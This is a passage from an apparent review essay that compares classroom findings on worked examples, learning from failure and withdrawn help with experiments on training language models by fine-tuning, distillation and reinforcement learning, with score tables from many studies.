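Adding the student's own wrong attempt to the correct solution raised scores by 2.4 to 3.2 points. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the failure-first prediction directly, because it compares the same kind of demonstration with and without the student's failure.

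However, almost all of the benefit disappeared when the two solutions were no longer anonymous, even though the student could still see its mistake. A student that can tell which solution is correct has little reason to solve the problem, and usually copies that solution. The wrong attempt seems to help mainly by forcing the student to work out which solution to trust. In a classroom, by contrast, failing first is supposed to help even though the teacher tells students which solution is correct.

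Used on their own, the prompts that listed only wrong answers raised the 2B student's scores by 1.1 points on text, 0.9 on images and 0.4 on video. They can't have done this by preventing the student from copying a correct solution, because they didn't contain one. They also give the student extra attempts, but doubling the number of ordinary attempts added only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 points. So seeing its own mistakes together may help the student slightly, even without the solution.

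### Someone else's failure

Students who watched another student's whole failed attempt learned at least as much from the lesson as those who had tried the problem themselves. To test this in a model, one could keep the correct solution in Lee and colleagues' prompts but replace the model's own wrong attempt with another model's. If the model learned just as much, the benefit would come from comparing a right answer with a wrong one rather than from having failed.

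A model's own mistakes should be more useful to learn from because they are the ones it tends to make. If a model writes the wrong "3" with probability 0.7, a correction can improve its answers a great deal. If another model makes a mistake that this one would make only 1 per cent of the time, correcting it can improve this model's answers very little. This reason doesn't depend on the experience of failing, so attempts by another model with the same weaknesses should do nearly as well.

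Some models can learn from other models' failures without seeing a correction. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) used SFT to train two students on 2,500 of DeepSeek-V3.2's failed attempts at command-line tasks. The 32B student then solved 16.1 per cent of the test tasks, slightly more than the 15.4 per cent it solved after training on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The 8B student did worse with the failed attempts, solving 3.5 per cent compared with 5.6 per cent after training on the successful ones.

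This resembles the German experiment, in which only students with enough prior knowledge benefited from watching a failure. But those students then had a lesson that explained what was wrong, while the 32B model learned to imitate the failed attempts. Failed attempts can still contain useful habits, such as inspecting files and checking the result of a command.

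## Which examples can a model learn from?

According to the fit prediction, a model learns more from correct solutions near its own level than from an expert's most advanced ones.

### Solutions that are too advanced

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue et al., 2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. In one comparison, the students learned from either long, self-questioning solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the other, they learned from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion weights. Both teachers in each pair had solved every training problem correctly, so accuracy could not explain differences in the students' scores. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

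| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
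| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with 3 billion weights or fewer did better with short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with long solutions. Teacher size mattered less for small students, and only the three smallest did better with the 3B teacher. The 3B teacher was also weaker than the largest students, which can do harm for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

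Li, Yue and colleagues call this pattern the small model learnability gap. The gap was narrower for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size. This suggests that knowledge of the subject matters as well as size, which makes the comparison with students more plausible.

To fix this, they mixed one long solution with every four short ones. The 3B Qwen student then scored 45.9, compared with 40.3 on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone. The 3B Llama student scored 35.1, about two points above its better score on either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio raised the Qwen student's score to 45.8.

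Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated the two comparisons with the Qwen students and added a missing baseline, the students' scores before training. Training had made the students worse in most cases, whichever solutions they studied. The short solutions may therefore have given better results only because they did less harm.

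The original test of the remedy changed the batch size as well as the mix of teachers. The mixed runs updated the model after every 20 solutions and the others after every two, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used batches of 20 in all the runs, a 7B student did at least as well with the large teacher's solutions alone as with the mixture. They did not repeat this check with the 3B students. The remedy might still help those students, but the original scores are poor evidence that it does.

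They then chose tasks on which the students had more to learn: 15 kinds of reasoning puzzle on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. They trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and training now helped on most tasks. When they compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion weights, the results matched the fit prediction on eight of the 11 tasks where training helped consistently. The smaller teacher was better for the smallest students, and its advantage shrank or reversed for larger students. When they compared short and long solutions, only two of ten tasks showed the corresponding pattern.

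The averages across all 15 tasks depend on which problems the teachers supplied:

| Source of solutions | Every problem that teacher solved | Only problems both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|
| 14B teacher | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| 72B teacher | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| Short solutions | 68.1 | 64.9 |
| Long solutions | 69.1 | 66.1 |

The fit prediction compares solutions to the same problems, so the last column is the relevant one. There, the weaker teacher was 1.4 points better, but the long solutions were 1.2 points better than the short ones. Most of these scores come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so neither difference is strong evidence.

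A developer would normally use every problem the teacher can solve, and a stronger teacher solves more. In a task about closing brackets in the correct order, the 72B teacher supplied 90 correct solutions and the 14B teacher supplied 49. Their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average, but by only 3.25 when both teachers supplied the same problems. The stronger teacher therefore helped mainly by supplying more examples rather than better explanations.

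### Rewriting an expert's solution for the student

A developer can rewrite a strong teacher's solutions instead of choosing a different teacher. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* that reasoning models learn to find answers, not to explain them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often follows a wrong approach for a while before abandoning it.

Luo and colleagues used GRPO to train a second model to rewrite solutions that contain abandoned paths. The reward was higher when the student model assigned the new text a high probability, and when the text led the student to much the same answer as the original did. A rewrite received no reward if a judge model still detected an abandoned path in it. They then rewrote the 8,819 such solutions in a training set of 30,000 and left the rest unchanged.

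| Student | Tests | Untrained | Original solutions | With rewritten solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | Mathematics | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B | General | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Mathematics | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | General | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |

Rewriting the solutions added about 2.4 points in mathematics for every student. On general tests, it added 14.7 points for the 7B model, but most of that gain came from avoiding the harm done by the original solutions, which had lowered the model's score by 13.6 points.

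The gain in mathematics might come from fitting the text to the student or simply from clearer writing. To separate these, Luo and colleagues trained the 3B Llama student on text they had rewritten for other models. The student scored 31.5 with the original text and 33.9 with text rewritten for it, compared with 33.0 with text rewritten for the 7B Qwen model and 32.3 with text rewritten for the 1B Llama model. Text rewritten for another model produced between a third and two thirds of the gain, so fit seems to matter somewhat, though differences this small could change in another run.

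One result is hard to reconcile with the fit explanation. When the rewriter was applied to randomly chosen solutions, from a quarter of the set to all of it, the 7B model scored at most 52.7 on the general tests, which is lower than with no rewriting. If text that is easy for the student to predict were always better, rewriting everything should have helped most.

### Learning from wrong solutions

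Teachers sometimes show a class a wrong solution on purpose. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared these erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem solving. Erroneous examples had a small advantage (g = 0.136). They worked better when students had to explain the error or received an explanation of it.

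That average may hide differences between learners. In mathematics, Barbieri and colleagues found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a guide for teachers from the university UMPI, describes a 2025 review of 40 studies in which Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer concluded that the benefit depends on the support students get, the complexity of the task and what they already know. UMPI advises teachers to pair errors with prompts such as "Why is this step wrong?" and to avoid overwhelming novices.

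Models can learn from wrong solutions without any such explanation. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, of which 22,222 were correct and 25,778 wrong. They then trained separate copies of several models on each set with SFT. On mathematics tests, the copies trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two groups scored within about a point of each other on average.

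Training on wrong solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems themselves by 21.5 points, compared with 23.3 for correct ones, so the students did not simply memorise the wrong answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and carrying a long derivation through to the end. Models also improved on other tests after training only on problems they had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Those demonstrations can't have taught them much about how to solve the problems, which fits the same conclusion.

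Variety in the problems also mattered little. Sampling 128 solutions to each of 500 problems worked about as well as sampling four solutions to each of 16,000. By contrast, the students in Paas and Van Merriënboer's geometry experiment learned more from examples of two types of problem than from examples of only one. But 500 randomly chosen competition problems already cover many types, so the model experiment had no condition that narrow.

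Other experiments also found that models can learn from wrong solutions, but some found a larger disadvantage compared with correct ones. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7B student improved from 30.7 to 43.8 per cent after training on a 1.5B teacher's wrong solutions. A 14B student scored 50.3 per cent after training on a different teacher's wrong solutions and 53.5 per cent after training on that teacher's correct ones. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports similar effects from 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), training on a stronger model's wrong solutions could work better than training on correct solutions written by people.

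Part of the reason may be that wrong solutions tend to come from harder problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions with training on only the 421 correct ones among them. The model scored 50.0 per cent on AIME 2025 with the unfiltered set and 43.3 per cent with the correct solutions. Filtering out the wrong answers had also removed many of the long attempts at difficult problems and more than half of the training data.

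Dataset size also complicates another result from Yu, Liang and colleagues. When a small model had only 512 correct solutions to learn from, adding five wrong ones for each raised its average from 20.4 to 26.4 per cent. The benefit shrank when more correct solutions were available. But the model went through each dataset 15 times, so adding the wrong solutions also gave it about six times as many updates.

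### How much damage a solution can take

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged solutions to find out which parts a model needs. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by QwQ and then on altered versions of them. For the examples with wrong answers, they used an equal number of other QwQ solutions. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

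| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

The order of the steps mattered more than whether each was correct. Shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, while wrong answers lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Most of that drop came from AIME 2024, where the model solved three fewer of the 30 questions.

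Simple arithmetic may explain the strange figures for random digits. If a program replaces 70 per cent of the digits with random ones, the original digit survives 30 per cent of the time and is picked again by chance another 7 per cent, so it appears 37 per cent of the time. Each of the other nine digits appears only 7 per cent of the time. A model that learns these proportions will still assign the correct digit the highest probability. If the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely and the model learns to write numbers at random.

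The same reasoning may explain why wrong solutions do so little harm. Mistakes differ from one solution to the next, while good habits recur in nearly all of them. If every solution contained the same mistake, the model could learn that too.

Deleting all the reasoning steps left only the final write-up, and the model trained on it did worse than without training. Li, Cao and colleagues infer that students need examples of dead ends and recoveries. Luo and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that solutions without abandoned paths were generally better for their students. Size might explain the difference, since Li and Cao's student had 32 billion weights and Luo's had between 1 and 7 billion. The solutions also differed, because deleting steps leaves gaps in the argument that aren't there in a solution that never took a wrong path.

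### Why the loss decides what a wrong solution teaches

SFT on the wrong solution "2x + 3 = 14. Subtract 3: 2x = 11. Divide by 2: x = 5.5." raises the probability of every token in it. The model becomes more likely to write the mistaken "3" in the first equation, but also to subtract and then divide, which are the right steps for that equation.

Reinforcement learning can push the other way. Jian, Ramkumar and Song, in *Granularity-Aware Off-Policy Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Expert Demonstrations*, use a method called RLOO, which weights each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts in its group. Their checker gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a readable answer with wrong arithmetic, and 0 for an unreadable one. If one attempt in a group of four is correct and three are readable but wrong, each wrong attempt gets the weight

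0.1 − (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.3

and training makes it less likely. If the other three attempts are all unreadable, the same wrong attempt gets 0.1 − 0 = +0.1, and training makes it more likely. The text is identical in both cases, and only its weight in the loss has changed.

Penalizing a wrong solution also penalizes its good steps, and what replaces the mistake depends on the probabilities the model already gives to other tokens. Suppose the model gives the wrong token "3" a probability of 0.7, the correct token "6" a probability of 0.2 and all other tokens a total of 0.1. If a penalty lowers "3" to 0.4 and the other tokens keep their proportions, "6" rises to 0.4. If "6" had started at 0.001, nearly all of the freed probability would go to other wrong tokens. Penalties therefore work best when the model already gives the right answer a meaningful probability, while SFT on a wrong solution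 can introduce habits that the model lacks.

A developer can also leave the mistake out of the loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains on texts that contain a first answer, a critique and, where necessary, a revision. If the first answer is wrong, the model can read it but is trained only on the critique and revision. Of these methods, this is the closest to a teacher explaining an error. It teaches the model to correct a mistake, but not directly to avoid making it.

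A teacher can tell a student that an example is wrong, and the student can then avoid the mistake and keep the good steps. But if an SFT text began with "This solution is wrong", training would still raise the probability of every wrong token that followed, so the model would learn to write wrong solutions after that sentence.

The loss also affects how much a model learns from a difficult solution. Some researchers replace the usual SFT loss with −p, where p is the token's probability, which changes the push from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For the expert's "6", which has a probability of 0.2, the push falls from 0.8 to 0.16. For a token with a probability of 0.001, the push almost disappears. The model therefore learns mostly from steps to which it already assigns a fairly high probability.

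Yu, Liang and colleagues found that this loss worked better than the ordinary loss for simple solutions but worse for long and complex ones. This is the reverse of what we would expect if examples near the learner's level were always best. The researchers did not tune the training settings separately for the two losses, so the comparison is not final.

### When an explanation becomes a crutch

In the Leiden bachelor's thesis *From Classroom to Context Window*, Arif (2026) tried to turn the worked-example effect into a training format. The task was to correct English learners' grammar, and the model was Pythia-410M, a small language model. Arif trained one version on 19,892 faulty sentences with their corrections, and another on the same pairs with an explanation between each sentence and its correction. For "It's difficult answer at the question", the explanation was that the correction adds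 "to" and removes "at".

Arif measured precision, the share of the model's changes that were right, and recall, the share of real errors it fixed. The overall score, F0.5, combines them and gives more weight to precision. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Training | Explanation at the test | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections only | No | 34.7 | 22.5 | 31.29 |
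| Corrections with explanations | No | 31.9 | 3.4 | 11.73 |
| Corrections with explanations | Yes | 66.4 | 56.7 | 64.17 |

When tested without explanations, the second version fixed only about one error in 30. When it did change something, its changes were right nearly as often as the first version's. It had learned how to correct a sentence but not how to notice that one needed correcting, because it had always had the explanation for that.

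The score of 64.17 also does not show better grammar, because a program had generated the test explanations from the reference corrections, so they showed the model which words to add or remove. The training also left the explanations out of the loss, so the model learned to follow an explanation but not to write one, whereas in ordinary SFT on worked solutions it learns to write every step. The thesis therefore leaves open whether explanations would help a model that had to produce them itself. It does support the narrower practical lesson that a model can come to depend on information it will not have later.

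### Copying the form of a solution

Jian and colleagues varied the amount of detail in demonstrations that a model did learn to write. Their task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 64 from 63, 95 and 96 as 63 + (96 − 95). They trained a 0.5B model with RLOO on its own attempts and with SFT on demonstrations at the same time. The demonstrations averaged about two, five or 14 steps, and the researchers tried nine weights for the SFT part.

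The researchers had expected a medium level of detail to work best. Without demonstrations, the model solved 60.5 per cent of the problems with one attempt. The 27 runs with demonstrations scored between 50.4 and 64.1 per cent, and no level of detail was consistently better than the others. With only 50 test problems and one run per setting, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points.

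The form of the answers changed much more. Without demonstrations, the model gave more than one final answer in 59 per cent of its responses, and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Short and medium demonstrations nearly eliminated the extra answers at an SFT weight of 0.15. The most detailed demonstrations needed a weight of 0.4, perhaps because they contained several attempts themselves. Responses also shrank from about 500 words to 220 at the same point, which left less room for a second answer.

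A model can copy the form of reasoning without becoming more accurate. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted 67 per cent of the reasoning steps from the training examples, the student still learned to use words such as "wait" 45 times as often as before, and its responses became nine times as long, but it scored lower than the untrained model.

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether distilled models also learn when to think longer. They compared the length of models' reasoning on arithmetic and logic problems with the time people took to solve them. The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, so it generally reasoned at greater length on problems that took people longer. The correlation averaged 0.34 for six student models distilled from R1, lower than the 0.53 for comparable models that weren't distilled. The students also used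 about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the students copied how much the teacher writes without learning when writing more is useful. Their mimicry hypothesis is named after a Chinese saying about a person who copies the way people walk in Handan and forgets how to walk normally. The comparison goes too far for these students, because all six were more accurate than their counterparts, and the average rose from 85.7 to 90.0 per cent. They had learned something about solving problems, even if they divided their effort less well. Human reaction times are also an imperfect standard, since a problem that takes people longer need not require more text from a model.

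The saying fits the smallest students better. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights. They made the teachers by blending the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answer model in six proportions, and used only problems that every blend had solved. The students closely followed their teachers in response length and use of words such as "wait", but in 41 of 54 teacher-student combinations, the student scored lower than before training.

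Accuracy rose as the teachers' solutions became shorter, mostly because more of the students' answers ended before the length limit. Li, Yue and colleagues also describe a small student that, after training on long solutions, kept repeating its thoughts and failed to stop. Part of the learnability gap may therefore come from answers that small models never finish, rather than from reasoning too advanced for them to follow.

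## Partial solutions and help that is gradually withdrawn

A teacher can also show part of a solution, and show less of it as the student improves. Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson proposed removing one step at a time. In the three-step problem about drawing a red ball and then a white one, a student would first read all the steps. In later problems of the same kind, the student would work out the last step, then the last two, and finally the whole solution. In *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (2002), Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues compared these faded examples with complete examples that were each followed by a problem to solve. Fading led to better results on problems similar to those in training, and it worked better when the last step was removed first than when the first step was.

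Fading does not always help. In Reisslein and colleagues' experiment with engineering students, a third group received faded examples and did no better overall than the groups that alternated between whole examples and whole problems. A fixed schedule may remove steps too early for some students and too late for others. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving*, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2010) compared a fixed schedule with an adaptive version that removed steps only once the student seemed to understand them. They ran the comparison in a laboratory and in a classroom with the Cognitive Tutor. In both experiments, students learned most from the adaptive version and least from solving every problem themselves.

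Partial solutions can also help when they are not gradually withdrawn. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners*, Tithi, Tian and colleagues (2025) taught logic proofs to 155 computer science undergraduates. Each student alternated between solving problems and studying one kind of example. Students who filled in missing parts of a proof, or who found and fixed mistakes in one, did better on the final test than students who only read finished proofs. Filling in missing parts helped students with little prior knowledge, while finding and fixing mistakes helped those with more.

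Koedinger and Aleven (2007) used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding when a teacher should give help and when to withhold it. Help prevents wasted effort, but a student who always receives a step never practises producing it. RLVR has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model given too much help can succeed without learning to solve the task alone.

### What half a solution leaves to learn

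Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 1,000, but in 30 per cent of attempts when given the first half of the solution. Providing the first half raises the share of eight-attempt groups with both successes and failures from 0.8 to 94 per cent. The model gets plenty of signal, but only about how to finish, because it doesn't write the first half and the training program leaves that half out of the loss.

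If every successful solution passes through a similar halfway point, then

unaided pass rate = chance of reaching the halfway point × chance of finishing from there

0.001 = 0.0033 × 0.3

Training might raise the chance of finishing from 0.3 to 0.9. The unaided pass rate would still be only 0.0033 × 0.9, or about 0.003, because the model reaches the halfway point as rarely as before.

A developer could now give only the first quarter. If the two quarters of the first half are equally hard, the model completes each with probability 0.058, since 0.058 × 0.058 is about 0.0033. The table shows what happens if training raises this probability to 0.9 for one quarter at a time.

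| Part the model has learned | Part it receives | Pass rate | Groups of eight with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First half | 0.3 | 94% |
| Second half | Nothing | 0.003 | 2% |
| Second half | First quarter | 0.052 | 35% |
| Last three quarters | Nothing | 0.047 | 32% |

If the developer gradually shortens the part of the solution that the model is given, the model has to find a series of successes that each have odds of about one in 20, instead of a single success with odds of one in 1,000. This is the best argument for fading in models, and it doesn't depend on working memory. But it assumes that learning to finish a solution teaches the model nothing about how to begin one.

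### An expert writes the beginning

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, developed a method called AdaBack that shortens the given part separately for each problem:

1. The program keeps a range for the share of the solution to reveal, at first from 0 to 100 per cent.
2. It picks a share at random from this range, and the model makes several attempts to finish the solution.
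3. If the average reward is below a threshold, that share becomes the new minimum, so the model gets at least as much help next time.
4. If the reward reaches the threshold, that share becomes the new maximum and the minimum returns to zero.
5. Now and then the program reveals nothing, so that the model also practises unaided.

The first test of AdaBack was an artificial task whose input is 16 binary digits. For each input digit, the model writes a digit of its own choice and then a check digit, which depends on the input digit, the chosen digit and the previous check digit. A model that guesses gets all 16 check digits right on average once in 65,536 attempts. SFT on 1,024 examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught a small Llama model only the format of the answer. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 training steps.

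They also compared AdaBack with R3, an earlier method that cuts solutions at several points and trains on all the resulting beginnings together. R3 does not withdraw this help as the model improves. On the digit task, it reached only 80 per cent of the full reward after more than 16,000 steps. The difference between the two methods was much smaller on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights, with the hardest problems on the left.

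| Training | DeepScaleR, 1B | DeepScaleR, 3B | MATH, 1B | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 1B | GSM8K, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 6.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 7.9 | 63.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 17.7 | 36.7 | 72.7 |
| R3 (fixed mixture) | 6.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| AdaBack (adaptive) | 9.0 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 39.2 | 73.3 |

AdaBack did better on the hardest problems and slightly worse on the easiest. This fits the arithmetic above, since a short solution has few parts for the model to learn one after another. But R3 also cuts solutions in different places, which Amani and colleagues think helped it on GSM8K, where each step has its own line. AdaBack brought no gain when a model could soon solve nearly all training problems, because ordinary reinforcement learning already had enough successes to reward.

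Other experiments suggest that a model can learn to start solutions by practicing finishing them. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, took the beginnings of correct solutions that a model had found after many attempts. When they trained the model only to continue from these beginnings, it also got better at solving the problems without them. They call this back-generalization. Their full method, which also includes unaided attempts, used half as much computation as SFT followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward, counting the computation used to find the solutions.

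Qu, Setlur and colleagues (*POPE*, 2026) likewise gave a model the beginnings of human solutions without gradually withdrawing them. For each problem, they looked for the shortest beginning from which the untrained model succeeded at least once. They then trained it on equal numbers of problems with and without these beginnings. The model solved 10 per cent more of the hard training problems than with standard reinforcement learning. Its best single-attempt score on competition mathematics was 58 per cent, compared with 48 per cent before training.

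They explain the transfer by noting that reasoning models often rework the steps they are given, and so also practise the earlier part of the problem. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing anything it had been given. It then solved more problems with the partial solution but fewer without it, as their explanation predicts. In the example above, reworking the given half would raise the chance of reaching the halfway point as well as the chance of finishing from it.

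The length of a partial solution is also a poor measure of how much it helps. Setlur and colleagues plotted accuracy on five problems against the share of the solution the model received. Accuracy stayed near zero until the text included a key idea, such as the name of a useful lemma, and then rose sharply. Cutting the text from 50 to 40 per cent of the solution might therefore change nothing, or it might remove the key idea.

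### An expert takes over after the model's own beginning

An expert can instead finish what the model has started. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, did this with models that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns of reading files, running tests and editing code. As in DAgger, the expert acts in situations the student has reached, but here it continues to the end:

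1. The program picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the bug until that turn.
3. The expert continues from there, without being told that another model did the earlier work.
4. The program runs the tests and keeps only successful repairs.
5. SFT trains the student on the expert's turns and leaves the student's own turns out of the loss.

In one case, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. Complete demonstrations rarely contain this kind of recovery.

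The table shows how many of 500 real bugs a 32-billion-weight student model fixed after different kinds of training. The expert model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 complete expert solutions | 36.0% |
| 961 complete solutions and 961 takeovers | 39.0% |
| 2,000 complete solutions and 961 takeovers | 40.0% |
| Takeovers with the student's own turns in the loss | 31.8% |

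A mixture of 1,922 solutions did better than 3,000 complete ones. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when SFT also trained the student on its own turns, even though all these repairs had passed the tests. Some successful runs contained long loops in which the student kept rereading the same files, and removing the most repetitive runs raised the score from 36.4 to 40.0 per cent.

Lauffer and colleagues did not gradually withdraw the expert's help, which would have meant letting the student work alone for longer as it improved. They did compare early and late takeovers by the expert in a smaller experiment. The student fixed 31.0 per cent of bugs after training on takeovers in the first few turns and 32.6 per cent after training on takeovers between turns 16 and 30, a difference of only eight bugs.

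An expert can sometimes help by doing only part of a task. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a teacher continue a student's work for a few steps and used the text whether or not the attempt succeeded. On questions that required facts from several documents, this beat the best result from complete demonstrations while using 20 per cent less teacher computation. On a set of command-line tasks, the saving was 83 per cent. In a simulation of household tasks, five-step continuations used 22 per cent fewer teacher tokens than full ones, with little loss of accuracy.

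They also tried continuing only the student's failed attempts, which gave about the same accuracy as continuing all kinds of attempts and cost 30 per cent less. This partly resolves the assistance dilemma for models, since a teacher can help only with failures without losing much accuracy. It doesn't show whether the amount of help should shrink during training.

### A teacher's text appears only in the prompt

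ZPPO, a method from Lee and colleagues, shows a student model a teacher's correct solution beside the student's own wrong one. The student reads the teacher's text but never trains to reproduce it. The help for a question stops all at once, rather than gradually, when at least half of the student's unaided attempts at it are correct.

They compared this kind of help with giving a hint and giving the beginning of a solution, which are both more common. All the methods in the table used reinforcement learning and repeated the hard questions. The scores are averages for a student model with 2 billion weights.

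| Help with hard questions | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Hint | 47.6 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| Beginning of a solution | 46.3 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| Correct and wrong solutions, unlabelled | 49.1 | 60.8 | 62.6 |

Training used only questions with images, and every kind of help was useful on tests with images. On text and video tests, giving the student the beginning of a solution led to worse results than giving no help, while the unlabelled pair still improved results. A student given a reliable beginning can simply continue from it, so the kind of help may matter as much as the amount.

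The full method, which also shows the student lists of its own wrong answers, helped small students most. It raised the average on image tests by 9.3 points for the smallest model and by 2.8 for one about eleven times as large. The larger student needed less help because it could already solve more questions, and many of those it failed were too hard for the teacher too. The table compares kinds of help but not when to stop giving it, so it does not show whether withdrawing the help was useful.

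### An easier form of the same problem

A developer can also make a problem easier without showing any of the solution. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, rewrote mathematics problems in several formats. One problem asks for the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that someone can cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. The answer is 21, and the easiest version offers 15, 18, 21 and 24 as choices. Training goes through four levels:

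1. The model chooses among four answers.
2. It chooses among ten answers.
3. It sees part of the answer, such as "1 _ _" for 101.
4. It gets the original problem with no help.

Each problem moves up a level when the model answers it correctly in at least half its attempts. The model must always write out the answer, not just the letter of a choice.

The 958 training problems came from a set that a Qwen model with 4 billion weights had failed to solve in 64 attempts at each problem. When given four answer choices, an untrained model was right 33.8 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 per cent, so if the model either knew the answer or guessed at random, about two thirds of its correct answers were guesses. Reinforcement learning would also reward the reasoning that accompanied those guesses, however poor it was.

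Chen and colleagues found signs that a model learns more from formats that give less help. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on correct answers collected in one format at a time. It then solved 11.1 per cent of the original problems after training with four choices, 15.5 per cent with ten, and 18.9 per cent with partly hidden answers.

The full method raised both models' averages on six tests, one of which consisted of problems the Qwen model had never solved, although Qwen's score on one set of competition problems fell by 1.4 points:

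| Training | Qwen, never-solved problems | Qwen, six-test average | Llama, never-solved problems | Llama, six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| GRPO on the original problems | 6.4 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 |
| GRPO with self-written hints | 7.7 | 36.2 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| Four levels of difficulty | 10.1 | 40.9 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

To test whether the progression mattered, they trained another copy of the model on a fixed mixture, with a quarter of the problems in each format. Its score on an Olympiad-level test levelled off, while the score of the model that moved through the levels kept rising. This supports fading, but the advantage may be small. In a separate experiment, SFT on a fixed mixture of three formats brought Qwen to 18.4 per cent on the same test, compared with 18.6 for the full method. The training methods differed, so the comparison is not direct, but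 it suggests that most of the gain on that test did not require a gradual progression.

### Whether the help has to fade

A method that gradually withdraws help can beat ordinary reinforcement learning just because it gives help at all. *QuestA* (2025), for example, reports that a model trained with partial solutions scored 2.8 points higher on average, when tested without help, than one given the same training without them. To find out whether withdrawing the help matters, researchers have to compare it with help that is never withdrawn.

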